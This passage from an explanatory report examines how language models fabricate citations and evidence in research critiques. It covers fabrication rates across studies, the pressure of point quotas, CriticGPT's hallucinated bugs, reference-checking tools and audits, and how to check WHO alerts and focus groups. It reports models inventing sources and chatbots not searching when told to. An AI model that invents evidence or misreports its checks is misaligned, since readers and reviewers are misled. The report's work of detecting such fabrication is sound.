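| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (ByteDance Seed) | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% |

The instructions probably pushed these rates up. They required exactly the requested number of references and prohibited an empty list, with "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies". A model that followed them could not list six good papers on a subject and state that it had no more. *GhostCite* presents the rates as a controlled baseline, not as an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. Its title-only rule also classifies some references in an unusual way. A real paper with a badly garbled title counts as invalid, while Haiku's answer about Karpathy would pass because the title exists.

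Fabrication rates from different studies can't safely be read as a trend, because the tasks differ. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *GhostCite* found a rate of 42.5% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 had to fill a quota of references in a narrow field and GPT-4 did not, so the higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's models became worse. Comparisons within each study are fairer, and they show that the choice of model makes a large difference.

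None of these rates describes the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in *GhostCite* came out in September 2025. In a more recent experiment, *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave unsolved mathematics research problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small model whose weights are public, and 38% of its responses contained at least one citation that appeared not to exist. This share of responses is not comparable with a share of all citations. The model also dates from 2025, and another model, Claude Opus 5, judged which citations were fabricated. But the researchers observed fabricated citations in all eight models they tried on such problems, so the fault was not limited to Qwen.

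*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited even when they had real web search results.

### Obscure topics fare worse, with exceptions

If models invent what they have rarely seen, they should cite famous papers accurately and make more up in thinly covered fields. The most direct support comes from a 2025 study by Niimi, summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. Niimi found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 improves accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Citation counts are a reasonable but indirect measure of how often a paper appears in the training text.

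Linardon and colleagues tested whether a topic's familiarity affects how often GPT-4o fabricates citations. As predicted, the rate was much lower for major depressive disorder (6%), which has an enormous literature, than for binge eating disorder (28%) or the less widely known body dysmorphic disorder (29%). The difference between general and specialised reviews was less clear. Overall, 17% of citations in the general reviews and 24% in the specialised ones were fabricated, a gap that could easily be chance. The specialised reviews had a higher rate than the general ones for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%) but a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%).

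Each combination of disorder and review type had only one review, and the specialised review of binge eating disorder contained 11 of the 35 fabrications. The statistical tests treated citations as independent, although citations in the same review share a prompt and build on the same text. The results therefore deserve less confidence than their small P-values suggest. A few dozen reviews for each combination would show whether the binge eating review was typical.

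*GhostCite* gives mixed support for the idea that models invent more citations on obscure topics. Across its 13 models, the share of invalid citations ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries, a much smaller field. But the share was 57% in artificial intelligence, a heavily studied field, which was higher than in formal languages or operating systems. One cause was Grok, whose citations in artificial intelligence were all invalid. Manual checks showed that it had mostly combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt. Field averages like these reflect differences in prompts and database coverage as well as obscurity.

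The models also did worse on recent work. Of the citations they dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those they dated to 2025. The simplest explanation is that a model's training text stops at some date and contains little about papers that appeared just before it. However, an invented paper has no true publication date, so these figures are based on the years the models gave. Some of the rise may come from a tendency to give invented papers recent dates.

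Critiques often need evidence that is both obscure and recent. A report's researchers have usually read the famous studies, so a useful outside objection is more likely to rest on a small trial or a local programme from the last few years. The invented focus groups in the GiveWell example, dated 2024 and placed in Kenya and Malawi, fit this description. The rates above come from tests of scholarly references and may understate the risk for such material, because journal articles leave many more traces in the training text than focus-group notes do. Measuring the rate for focus groups or official alerts would require a separate test.

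### The pressure to find something

People who ask for a critique often say how many points they want. GiveWell's prompt asked for 20–30, so a model with ten good objections would have to find at least ten more. *GhostCite* comes closest to testing the effect of such a quota. It varied the number of references requested from 10 to 30 and found no consistent effect on the share that were invalid. This is some evidence against the idea that longer lists are worse, but every prompt required a set number, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if the model could stop early. The quota was also for references, whereas a model could meet a quota of objections without citing anything.

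GPT-4o's specialised reviews in the study by Linardon and colleagues hint that a model may invent fewer sources if it stops before meeting a citation quota. They reported that only about a dozen trials had tested digital treatments for binge eating disorder, and fewer had done so for body dysmorphic disorder, yet the prompt required at least 20 citations on each. GPT-4o gave 24 citations on binge eating disorder, 11 of them invented, but only 17 on body dysmorphic disorder, 4 of them invented. Reviews can cite sources other than trials, and two reviews are too few to prove anything, but the comparison would be easy to repeat on a larger scale.

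Asking a model for novel objections may cause more invented evidence than asking for a set number of them. Researchers have probably already heard the well-documented objections, so a request for new ones pushes the model towards subjects that its training text barely covers. GiveWell also told the model to go beyond the supplied sources, which adds to the problem because the model then has to generate evidence from memory.

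The clearest measurements of what happens when a critic tries harder to find faults come from computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find errors in programs written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into the programs and recorded what they had changed. They then rated critiques of the altered code on whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, or contained nitpicks or "hallucinated bugs" (faults that were not there). OpenAI trained the critic on these ratings. In the evaluation, the raters did not know who or what had written each critique.

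CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. It also produced many more nitpicks and imaginary bugs than they did, though fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. Longer critiques were more likely both to catch the real bug and to include a false one. Models that caught more bugs also hallucinated more.

The researchers could adjust this trade-off when the critic was running. Their method repeatedly made the model pick out another passage of code and comment on it, which yielded 28 candidate critiques for each program. A second model had learned to predict the human ratings, and the software chose the critique with the highest value of

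$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus that the researchers set. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which were more thorough and contained more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models. For a research critique, the answer presumably depends on how expensive it is to check a false lead.

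A better critic can improve on both sides of this trade-off. CriticGPT without the search procedure was more precise and found more bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but with fewer nitpicks and imaginary bugs, mostly by deleting some of its comments. These results are from 2024 and involve short programs, where a reader can check the line to see whether the bug is there. The experiments covered false claims about the work under review but did not measure how often a critic invents outside evidence.

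Asking a model for more effort does not always lead it to invent more. In a follow-up to the mathematics test above, Son and colleagues gave the Qwen model the same 500 problems, but also told it to attempt the original problem and state which steps remained unresolved. The share of responses with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%, and the share that made no real attempt fell from 22% to zero. One likely reason is that a model working on a proof has less reason to cite anything than one surveying the literature. However, two AI judges rated only about 4% of solutions as correct in a sample that the researchers had collected for training, so the new instruction may have replaced some false references with false mathematics. The drop in fabricated citations is still a good reason to think that the wording of a critique prompt matters too.

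GiveWell did not measure how its prompt affected fabrication. Its staff changed several things at once as they developed the procedure, so we can't tell from GiveWell's experience whether asking for 20–30 points, or telling the model to go beyond its sources, made invented evidence more common. Finding out would require running the model repeatedly on the same reports with and without each instruction, then searching for every source it cited, including those in critiques that nobody wanted to pursue.

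## How can a formal reference be checked?

Searching for every cited source by hand is slow, but a formal reference gives software enough detail to do most of the searching. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from the reference lists of research papers. Software can check the references in a critique the same way if they are complete.

### The matching procedure

Checking tools differ in their details, but most follow some version of these steps:

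1. Extract each reference from the document as a separate piece of text.
2. Split it into fields: title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI.
3. Search for the title in several databases. Common choices are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs; OpenAlex, an open catalogue of over 250 million scholarly works; PubMed, for biomedicine; and Google Scholar.
4. Score the similarity between the cited title and the closest title found.
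5. Compare the authors and year with those of the work found.
6. Open the identifier and see whether it leads to the same work.
7. Send whatever fails to a person.

Many tools score titles by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, an audit of survey papers about AI, converts this distance into a percentage:

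$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\right)$$

Here $d(a,b)$ is the distance between the two titles, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths in characters. İlter treats a score of 85% or more as a match, a score from 50% to 85% as a careless reference to a real work, and anything lower as a "phantom".

Suppose the critique of the reading-glasses programme gives a full reference for its invented trial: "Okello, J. and Brandt, M. (2023). Spectacle abandonment among rural pupils. Journal of Pupil Eyesight, 14(2), 101–112", followed by a DOI. The closest title in any database is "Spectacle wear among rural pupils", a 2019 paper by Mensah and Lindqvist. (The journal and this paper are invented too.) Changing "abandonment" to "wear" takes 10 edits, and the longer title has 40 characters, so the titles are 75% similar. If only the titles were compared, the trial would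 count as a careless reference to Mensah and Lindqvist's paper under İlter's thresholds. Comparing the other fields prevents this mistake, because neither author matches and the years are four apart.

The invented trial's DOI opens a real article about soil drainage. İlter's software checks identifiers before titles and accepts a reference as soon as its DOI opens a page, so it would have accepted this one without comparing titles. This is a serious gap, because in the study by Linardon and colleagues, most of the DOIs on GPT-4o's fabricated citations also opened real but unrelated articles.

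A person can check whether the reference is correct by opening volume 14, issue 2 of the journal. No index covers everything, but an issue's contents page lists every article in that issue. If another article occupies pages 101–112, the reference is wrong as written. The checker should then search the authors' publication lists in case the trial appeared elsewhere, and treat the reference as fabricated if the trial isn't there.

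Some tools combine the comparisons into one score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) gives the title a weight of 60%, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. The invented trial would score 45 out of 100 if neither its authors nor its journal matched at all. A real title in the right journal with entirely false authors would score 75, and the reader could not tell from the score alone which field was wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) favours judging each field separately, because a wrong title and a wrong DOI require different corrections.

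Critiques often cite only authors and a year, such as "Okello and Brandt (2023)", which leaves no title to search for. The reader then has to ask the model for the full reference before starting the procedure. The model may invent the missing details, but the reader can look them up.

### Why expert reviewers miss false references

The 100 false references that Ansari classified had all got past expert reviewers. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and found the references in 53 of them, each of which had gone to between three and five reviewers. Ansari gave every reference one main fault and one additional fault:

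| Category | What is wrong | Main fault | Additional fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
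| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but belongs to no real work | 1 | 63 |

The most common combination, with 50 cases, was a completely fabricated reference with a title that suited the field. Other references also included a working link. One had an invented title about automatic video annotation and an identifier that opened a real preprint by other people. Another listed nine power-systems researchers who had published together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume, issue and pages.

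Ansari argues that these combinations defeat the quick checks a busy reviewer might make, such as whether the title fits the subject, whether the link works or whether the names are familiar. A reviewer can expose a false reference by checking that the title, authors, venue, year and identifier all belong to the same work.

This explanation is plausible, but Ansari studied the references, not the reviewers. Two references containing obvious placeholder text still reached publication, which suggests that some reviewers never looked at the reference list. The 63 suitable-sounding titles are also weak evidence of why reviewers missed them, since a model asked for a paper on a subject will nearly always produce a title that fits. Ansari did all the coding himself and acknowledges that the line between partial corruption and total fabrication can be unclear.

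False references are also hard to find by sampling. Of the 53 NeurIPS papers, 49 had only one or two. If two of a paper's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has only a 24% chance of finding at least one, while software can check all 40.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that peer review catches few fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references to publication and found that 85.3% of the suspected hallucinations remained. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a false citation. It got through several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

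### Two audits with very different totals

Topaz later led an audit of the biomedical literature. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) report 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. Zhao and colleagues, led from Cornell University, estimate that 146,932 fabricated references appeared in 2025.

The *Lancet* audit covered about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The researchers checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database. Software compared each reference with that record and flagged mismatches. Automatic filters then removed parsing errors, and a language model screened out real works cited under informal titles. The researchers searched for the remaining references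 in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts, and their judgements gave a precision of 91%. The check was not designed to measure how many fabricated references the software had missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

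Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PMC and three preprint repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They matched 95.1% of the references using an index built from OpenAlex and another catalogue, Semantic Scholar. Removing non-academic sources and cleaning up badly extracted titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further. They did not try to identify individual fabrications.

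Some real references always fail such a search, so the researchers used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. In simplified form, their estimate for a given month is

$$H_t = (u_t - u_0)\,N_t$$

where $u_t$ is the share of references that went unmatched that month, $u_0$ is the share before language models were in wide use, and $N_t$ is the number of references. If 1% went unmatched before and 1.27% do now, the excess is 0.27%, or 27 in every 10,000. For August 2025, they put the excess at 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PMC, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Their data ended that month, and the figure of 146,932 assumes that the trends continued to December.

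Zhao and colleagues audited more repositories than Topaz and colleagues, but this explains only a small part of the gap between their results. Zhao and colleagues estimate roughly 12,700 hallucinated references for August 2025, 8,140 of them in PMC. The PMC figure for that one month is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in PMC's open-access papers over more than three years.

Comparing rates gives a similar result. The *Lancet* letter reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. At an average of about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one in 7,700 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for PMC, or about one in 370, which is some twenty times higher.

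Most of this difference probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's requirement that a reference have a PubMed identifier. An invented study has no PubMed record, so it can enter the audit only with another article's identifier. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers or PMC probably add many of the identifiers, using software that sometimes matches an invented reference to a real article. If so, the audit found only the inventions that had received a wrong identifier. According to Topaz and colleagues, the 28.5 million references without an identifier were mostly to websites, books and grey literature, but they probably also include many inventions. The same reader described a 2025 materials-science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit could not have caught them because their DOIs did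 not work and the paper was outside PMC.

The two audits also define fabrication differently. The *Lancet* audit counted an individual reference as fabricated only if it failed every test, and the screening model may have discarded some fabricated references along with the informal titles. Zhao and colleagues count every unmatched title above the baseline, whatever the reason, so their estimate is sensitive to changes in the baseline. If ordinary match failures in PMC had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, perhaps because the databases were slow to add new papers, that would account for over a third of the 0.27% excess. The researchers report that their estimates held up under several alternative tests. They also found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44.

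The *Lancet* total is best read as a minimum, and the Cornell-led figure as a less certain estimate of the full total. An editor correcting individual papers needs a list like the one Topaz and colleagues compiled, because a statistical excess does not show which references are false. Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source.

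### Real works that fail and invented works that pass

A search can fail because the software misread the reference. İlter classed 939 of 5,514 citations (17%) as phantoms, but by İlter's own breakdown 737 of these were probably real papers whose references were garbled when software extracted them from PDFs. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, had no recognisable match. The other 154 had dead DOIs, at least 33 of which the extraction software seems to have cut short.

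İlter nevertheless argues that 17% is probably too low, because another 1,780 citations could not be resolved either way and some of those may be false. But this treats the 737 garbled references as if they were missing works. The paper has since been retitled *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

*Testing Our Foundations* also found that most of the suspicious references in computing education papers were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary mistakes. Manual checking identified 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. References should be easier to extract from a critique, which is usually plain text.

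Informal titles cause false alarms too. Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which is probably a real article about people with intellectual disabilities entering adulthood. The full title has 114 characters and the shortened one has 46, so their Levenshtein similarity can't exceed about 40%. İlter's thresholds would classify the reference as a phantom but count the invented glasses trial, at 75%, as real. A lower threshold would accept the reference but also more invented ones, so it is safer to have a person read the doubtful cases.

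Real works can be missing from a database, especially if they are older books or come from small or foreign-language journals, so it helps to search several databases. Google Scholar helps most with obscure works because it covers so much, but it also contains entries for works that do not exist.

Tay, a librarian, explains where these entries come from in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar tries to match each reference in the papers it indexes to a document. When it can't find one, it may create a record from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". The record usually has no abstract or full-text link, but it has a citation count that grows as more papers cite the same title. Tay thinks Google Scholar probably requires several papers to cite a work before it creates a record.

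Many of these records are for real works, such as print-only books and some of Tay's own blog posts. But one record that Tay examined was for a nonexistent education paper with 43 citations. Two of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the error may have started with a person who misremembered a title or merged two real ones. Tay cautions that the citing papers were so poor that even their dates may be wrong.

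Once a record exists, a careless author can find it, assume that the paper is real and cite it, which raises its citation count again. Chatbots can also treat a fake paper as real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the education paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but not always.

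False references can also spread without Google Scholar. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. He thinks a model may have learned the false reference from its training text. Tay doubts that errors this rare could influence a model much. Finding the same reference in two papers does not show that the work exists, because both may have copied it from the same place.

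Ghost records probably caused both audits to undercount fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with that title, so a fabricated reference would pass if several papers had repeated it. They found that entries known only from citations had increased steeply since 2024. Topaz and colleagues also searched Google Scholar before calling a reference fabricated, so they may have missed some fabricated references for the same reason.

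A "[CITATION]" record is not evidence either way, so a checker should look for the work itself, or at least for a publisher's or library's record of it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such records for unmatched references, but their matching software can still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, which wrongly adds to that paper's citation count.

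### How accurate are the tools?

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five free tools on the same 104 references from three documents. One of the tools, described in *CheckIfExist* (2026), searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The researchers had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33 of them, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, bad DOIs and works they could not verify.

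| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but wrongly flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker, which relies on local copies of three computer-science databases, raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the problem references. HalRef's precision was no better than the 32% a tool would score by flagging every reference. It is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences, so the test may have been unfair to it. The sample was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document. Still, Badalova and Mayr are right to recommend the tools for a first screening only.

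Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test for *CiteAudit*. Their system first looks for a reference among those it has already verified, then searches the web, and searches scholarly databases only if the case is still unresolved. A language model compares the fields at each search stage. They tested the system on 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. It found 444 (95%) of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 (5%) of the correct ones, so 75% of the references it flagged were faulty. GPTZero's software found 338 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 1,358 (47%) of the correct ones. GPTZero's published findings are more reliable than these results suggest, because its staff check what the software flags.

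The system's shortcut may be a weakness because it accepts a new reference without any search if its numerical representation is similar enough to that of a verified one. The threshold is 0.92, where 1 means identical. A copy of a real reference with one author changed could well exceed that threshold.

Shi and colleagues also tested the tools on references they had altered themselves. Some models performed differently on these than on references from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the artificial set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real one. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent, but their statistical test covers only GPTZero's success at finding faulty references, which was 72% in both sets. Results from real manuscripts are a better guide to how a tool will perform in use.

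When the researchers looked into the general chatbots' poor results, they also found that the chatbots did not reliably search even when told to. Anyone who asks a chatbot to check references should therefore ask for a link to each work and open it.

Published accuracy figures can also leave out false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* reports a test on references already known to be false, which measures how many the tool catches. A tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score, and the paper acknowledges that the test does not measure precision.

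The kind of text being checked also matters, because a smaller share of flags are right when few references are false. If the *CiteAudit* system kept the same accuracy on 1,000 references from published papers, 10 of them false, it would catch nine or ten and raise about 51 false alarms, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. If the 1,000 references came from closed-book text and 200 were fabricated, the rate Linardon and colleagues found for GPT-4o, it would catch about 190 and raise 41 false alarms, so about 82% of its flags would be right. A flag on a reference in a closed-book critique therefore deserves more weight than the same flag on a reference in a published paper. It is still worth checking the journal before accusing anyone of citing a study that does not exist.

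## How can a focus group or an official alert be checked?

Software that matches titles is little use for grey literature, so the checker first has to work out who would have held the focus group or issued the alert. The next step is to find out whether that body publishes such items, where it publishes them, and whether it publishes all of them there.

Suppose the critique of the reading-glasses programme cites a health ministry's recall of a batch of lenses. Only the ministry could have issued it. If the ministry publishes every recall in one numbered series (a closed list), the checker can read the whole series, and a recall that isn't in it almost certainly never happened.

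A focus group of parents is harder to check. The charity, a university, a district official or a consultant could have organised it, and most of them would have had no reason to publish their notes. The checker therefore has no defined set of records to search, and may find no trace of a focus group that did take place.

### What a failed search is worth

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on this difference. Let $p$ be the probability, before any search, that the source exists. Let $r$ be the probability that the search would find the source if it did exist. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the source exists is

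$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + 1 - p}$$

The numerator is the chance that the source exists but the search misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the source doesn't exist.

Suppose 100 of 200 cited items exist, so $p$ is 0.5. A search of a nearly complete list, with $r$ at 0.95, finds 95 of the real items. Of the 105 items not found, only 5 (about 5%) are real. A web search for focus groups might have an $r$ of 0.4. It would find 40 of the real items, and 60 of the 160 items not found (about 38%) would be real.

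The starting probability matters too:

| Probability before the search | After a failed search, $r$ = 0.95 | After a failed search, $r$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 5% | 38% |
| 80% | 17% | 71% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measured. A checker who has already found two invented references in the same critique should start with a lower $p$. The checker can roughly estimate $r$ by running the same search for things that certainly exist. If the charity held ten focus groups of its own last year and a web search finds four of them, 0.4 is a reasonable guess for similar groups.

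Searching harder helps only a little if many real focus groups leave no public record. Suppose that half of them leave one and that a search finds 80% of those records, so $r$ is 0.4. A perfect search would raise $r$ only to 0.5 and lower the chance that the group exists from 38% to 33%. To lower that chance much further, the checker has to ask the people who might have run the group.

### The WHO's list of alerts

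GiveWell scanned the research literature for the WHO alerts on benzathine penicillin, but the WHO's website is a better place to look. The WHO issues its public warnings about dangerous products as numbered Medical Product Alerts and lists them all there. IDDO, a research group that shares data on infectious diseases, also gives the titles of 60 alerts from 2016 to early 2025 on its page *Medical Product Alerts*.

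None of the titles mentions benzathine penicillin. The closest is No 4/2017, on falsified penicillin V in Cameroon, but penicillin V is a different drug, taken by mouth. A search also has to cover benzathine penicillin's other names. RHD Action's *Global Status of BPG Report* lists "benzathine benzylpenicillin" and "penicillin G benzathine" as synonyms, and Pfizer sells the drug as Bicillin L-A. The report also warns that plain penicillin G and procaine benzylpenicillin are different drugs with similar names.

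IDDO's list of WHO alerts seems nearly complete. The WHO restarts its alert numbers each year, so most omissions leave a gap. For 2016 to 2024 the list has 57 alerts, and the only missing number is 1/2022. A similar table, the Egyptian Drug Authority's *WHO alert*, also goes straight from the last alert of 2021 to No 2/2022. The WHO may never have published a No 1/2022, though both lists could have omitted it. If one alert in 58 is missing, $r$ is about 0.98. This is slightly optimistic, because a missing alert at the end of a year would leave no gap.

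IDDO's list stops at No 3/2025, but GiveWell's tests ran until September 2025. The WHO issued No 4/2025, on contaminated fentanyl in Argentina, on 29 August, according to QUAMED's *WHO Medical Product Alert*. No 5 dates from 13 October, so the model could not have cited it or any later alert.

Other bodies also repeat the WHO's alerts, so a record of a real one is likely to survive. For example, Lebanon's health ministry keeps a copy of the WHO's *Medical Product Alert No. 2/2023* (2023). allAfrica's *Kenya On Alert After WHO Flagged Fake Kidney Transplant Injection in Rwanda* (2026) describes how Kenya's medicines regulator issued its own public alert when the WHO reported a falsified transplant drug in Rwanda, Bulgaria and Türkiye. Other bodies would probably also have repeated an alert about the standard treatment for syphilis in pregnancy.

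The WHO therefore very probably published no Medical Product Alert about benzathine penicillin between 2016 and the end of GiveWell's tests. GiveWell wrote "we think" but could state this more firmly.

Some WHO warnings go only to regulators. WHO's *Targeted Market Surveillance list* (2024) describes suspect products for national authorities and is marked as not to be shared with the public. A charity can't search documents like this, but it can ask a national regulator, or the WHO team that handles incidents involving such products, whether one exists.

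The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that a drug is of good quality. The WHO had received 1,500 reports of substandard or falsified products since 2013, according to Africanews' *Majority of medicines in developing countries substandard or falsified* (2017), and antibiotics were among the products reported most often. IDDO lists only eight alerts for 2016 and 2017 combined. Alerts can come late, too. The WHO had seen growing numbers of reports about falsified semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, since 2022, but according to Medical Brief's *WHO warning on fake diabetes, weight loss drugs*, the WHO's first official notice was the alert about three batches detected in 2023.

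### Invented or distorted?

The WHO does not appear to use "procurement alert" as a category. Its team responsible for substandard and falsified products uses the heading "Medical Product Alert" on its page, *Incidents and SF*. The WHO's prequalification programme, which assesses products for international buyers, labels items in a news feed "Announcement" or "Alerts" (WHO (2022) shows both). But the label alone is weak evidence that the model invented an alert, because "procurement alerts" is GiveWell's description in its list of lessons and the model may have put it differently.

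A more useful test is to look for a real notice that the model could have garbled. There are several candidates:

- *Shortage notices.* The WHO's regional office for the Americas published PAHO's *Shortages of benzathine penicillin* (2017), and Nurse-Findlay and colleagues report that countries began telling the WHO about shortages in 2015. These notices involve the right drug and the right organisation, but a shortage is not a quality defect.
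- *A recall in the United States.* In July 2025, Pfizer's subsidiary King Pharmaceuticals recalled some lots of Bicillin L-A after finding particles in them. CDC (2025), a letter from the US public health agency, asked health departments to consider saving the drug for pregnant patients. This was a quality problem with the right drug, during GiveWell's test period, but the notice did not come from the WHO.
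- *A British notice.* In March 2022 the UK regulator published a *Class 4 Medicines Defect Information* notice on benzathine penicillin, numbered EL(22)A/15. It concerned only the label on the water supplied for mixing the injection, and there was no recall.
- *An alert about another antibiotic.* The WHO's alert No 2/2023 covers a tetracycline eye ointment. QUAMED's *WHO Medical Product Alert* explains that five international procurers had independently found defects in their stock, and that at least 55 countries had received the affected batches. A model could have turned this into a "procurement alert", but it would also have had to change the drug.

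Each of these has some, but not all, of the features of the cited alerts. The shortage notices seem the most likely source because they combine the WHO, the drug and a problem with buying it. But nothing shows that the model drew on any of them, and it could have combined the same elements without using a particular notice.

If the model invented the alerts, GiveWell has nothing to read, but if it distorted a real shortage notice, GiveWell can read that notice to learn about a different risk, that clinics run out of the drug and pregnant women go untreated.

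Looking for the original can also turn up better evidence. WHO's *Sexually transmitted infections* calls the quality of the drug's active ingredient a concern, because neither WHO nor a stringent regulator has assured the quality of any available supply. It adds that bad experiences with low-quality products have put some health workers off using the drug, and that only one finished product has WHO prequalification. This supports the critique's worry about substandard treatment, but not its claim about alerts or falsified drugs. GiveWell could cite it in place of the invented evidence and ask its grantees which product they buy.

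### Finding out about the focus groups

No list could show whether anyone held the "Kenya and Malawi focus groups from 2024". An $r$ of 0.4 is probably a generous estimate of the chance that GiveWell's quick scan of the literature would have found them if they were real. Even with that $r$, if $p$, the chance before the scan that the groups took place, is 50%, finding nothing only lowers it to 38%. A lower $p$ is reasonable because the model could not support the claim when asked. If $p$ is 20%, the chance after the scan is 13%, which is still too high to say confidently that the groups never existed.

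A checker could ask people who run or study chlorine dispensers in the two countries. GiveWell (2021) names Evidence Action as the parent organisation of Dispensers for Safe Water, so Evidence Action's field staff would be good people to ask first. They would know about their own focus groups and might have heard of others. District water officials are also worth asking, since the critique is about their incentives. If a university ran the groups, its ethics committee probably has a record of approving them. GiveWell could also ask about the focus groups in the interviews it already plans.

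Answers from these people could change the estimate a good deal. Suppose the organisations contacted would have known of 90% of the real groups that fit the description. If none of them knows of such a group, a 50% chance that the group is real falls to about 9%.

If an organisation confirms that it held the focus groups, the checker should still ask what the participants discussed and, if possible, read the notes, because the citation's description is so loose. An organisation may well have held focus groups in Kenya and Malawi in 2024 to ask whether people disliked the taste of chlorine. Those groups would fit the citation but would not support the claim that free dispensers weaken officials' incentive to build pipes.

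This looseness also makes an invented source hard to expose, because it is almost impossible to disprove that somebody held a focus group somewhere in two countries during a particular year.

### Details that make an item checkable

The remedy is to ask for details that somebody could confirm or deny:

| Detail | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Ask its staff, and search the place where it publishes |
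| Date | Compare it with the programme's calendar, or find the right year in a numbered series |
| Place | Ask the local office or officials |
| Sample size | Compare it with attendance records, and judge how much the finding can support |
| Document number | Look up that number and see what the document is about |

The organisation is usually the most useful of these details because it can narrow the search to a nearly complete list. Nobody knows of every focus group in Malawi, but Evidence Action should know which ones it held there in 2024. The GiveWell citation gave a year and two countries, but no organisation, town, number of participants or report.

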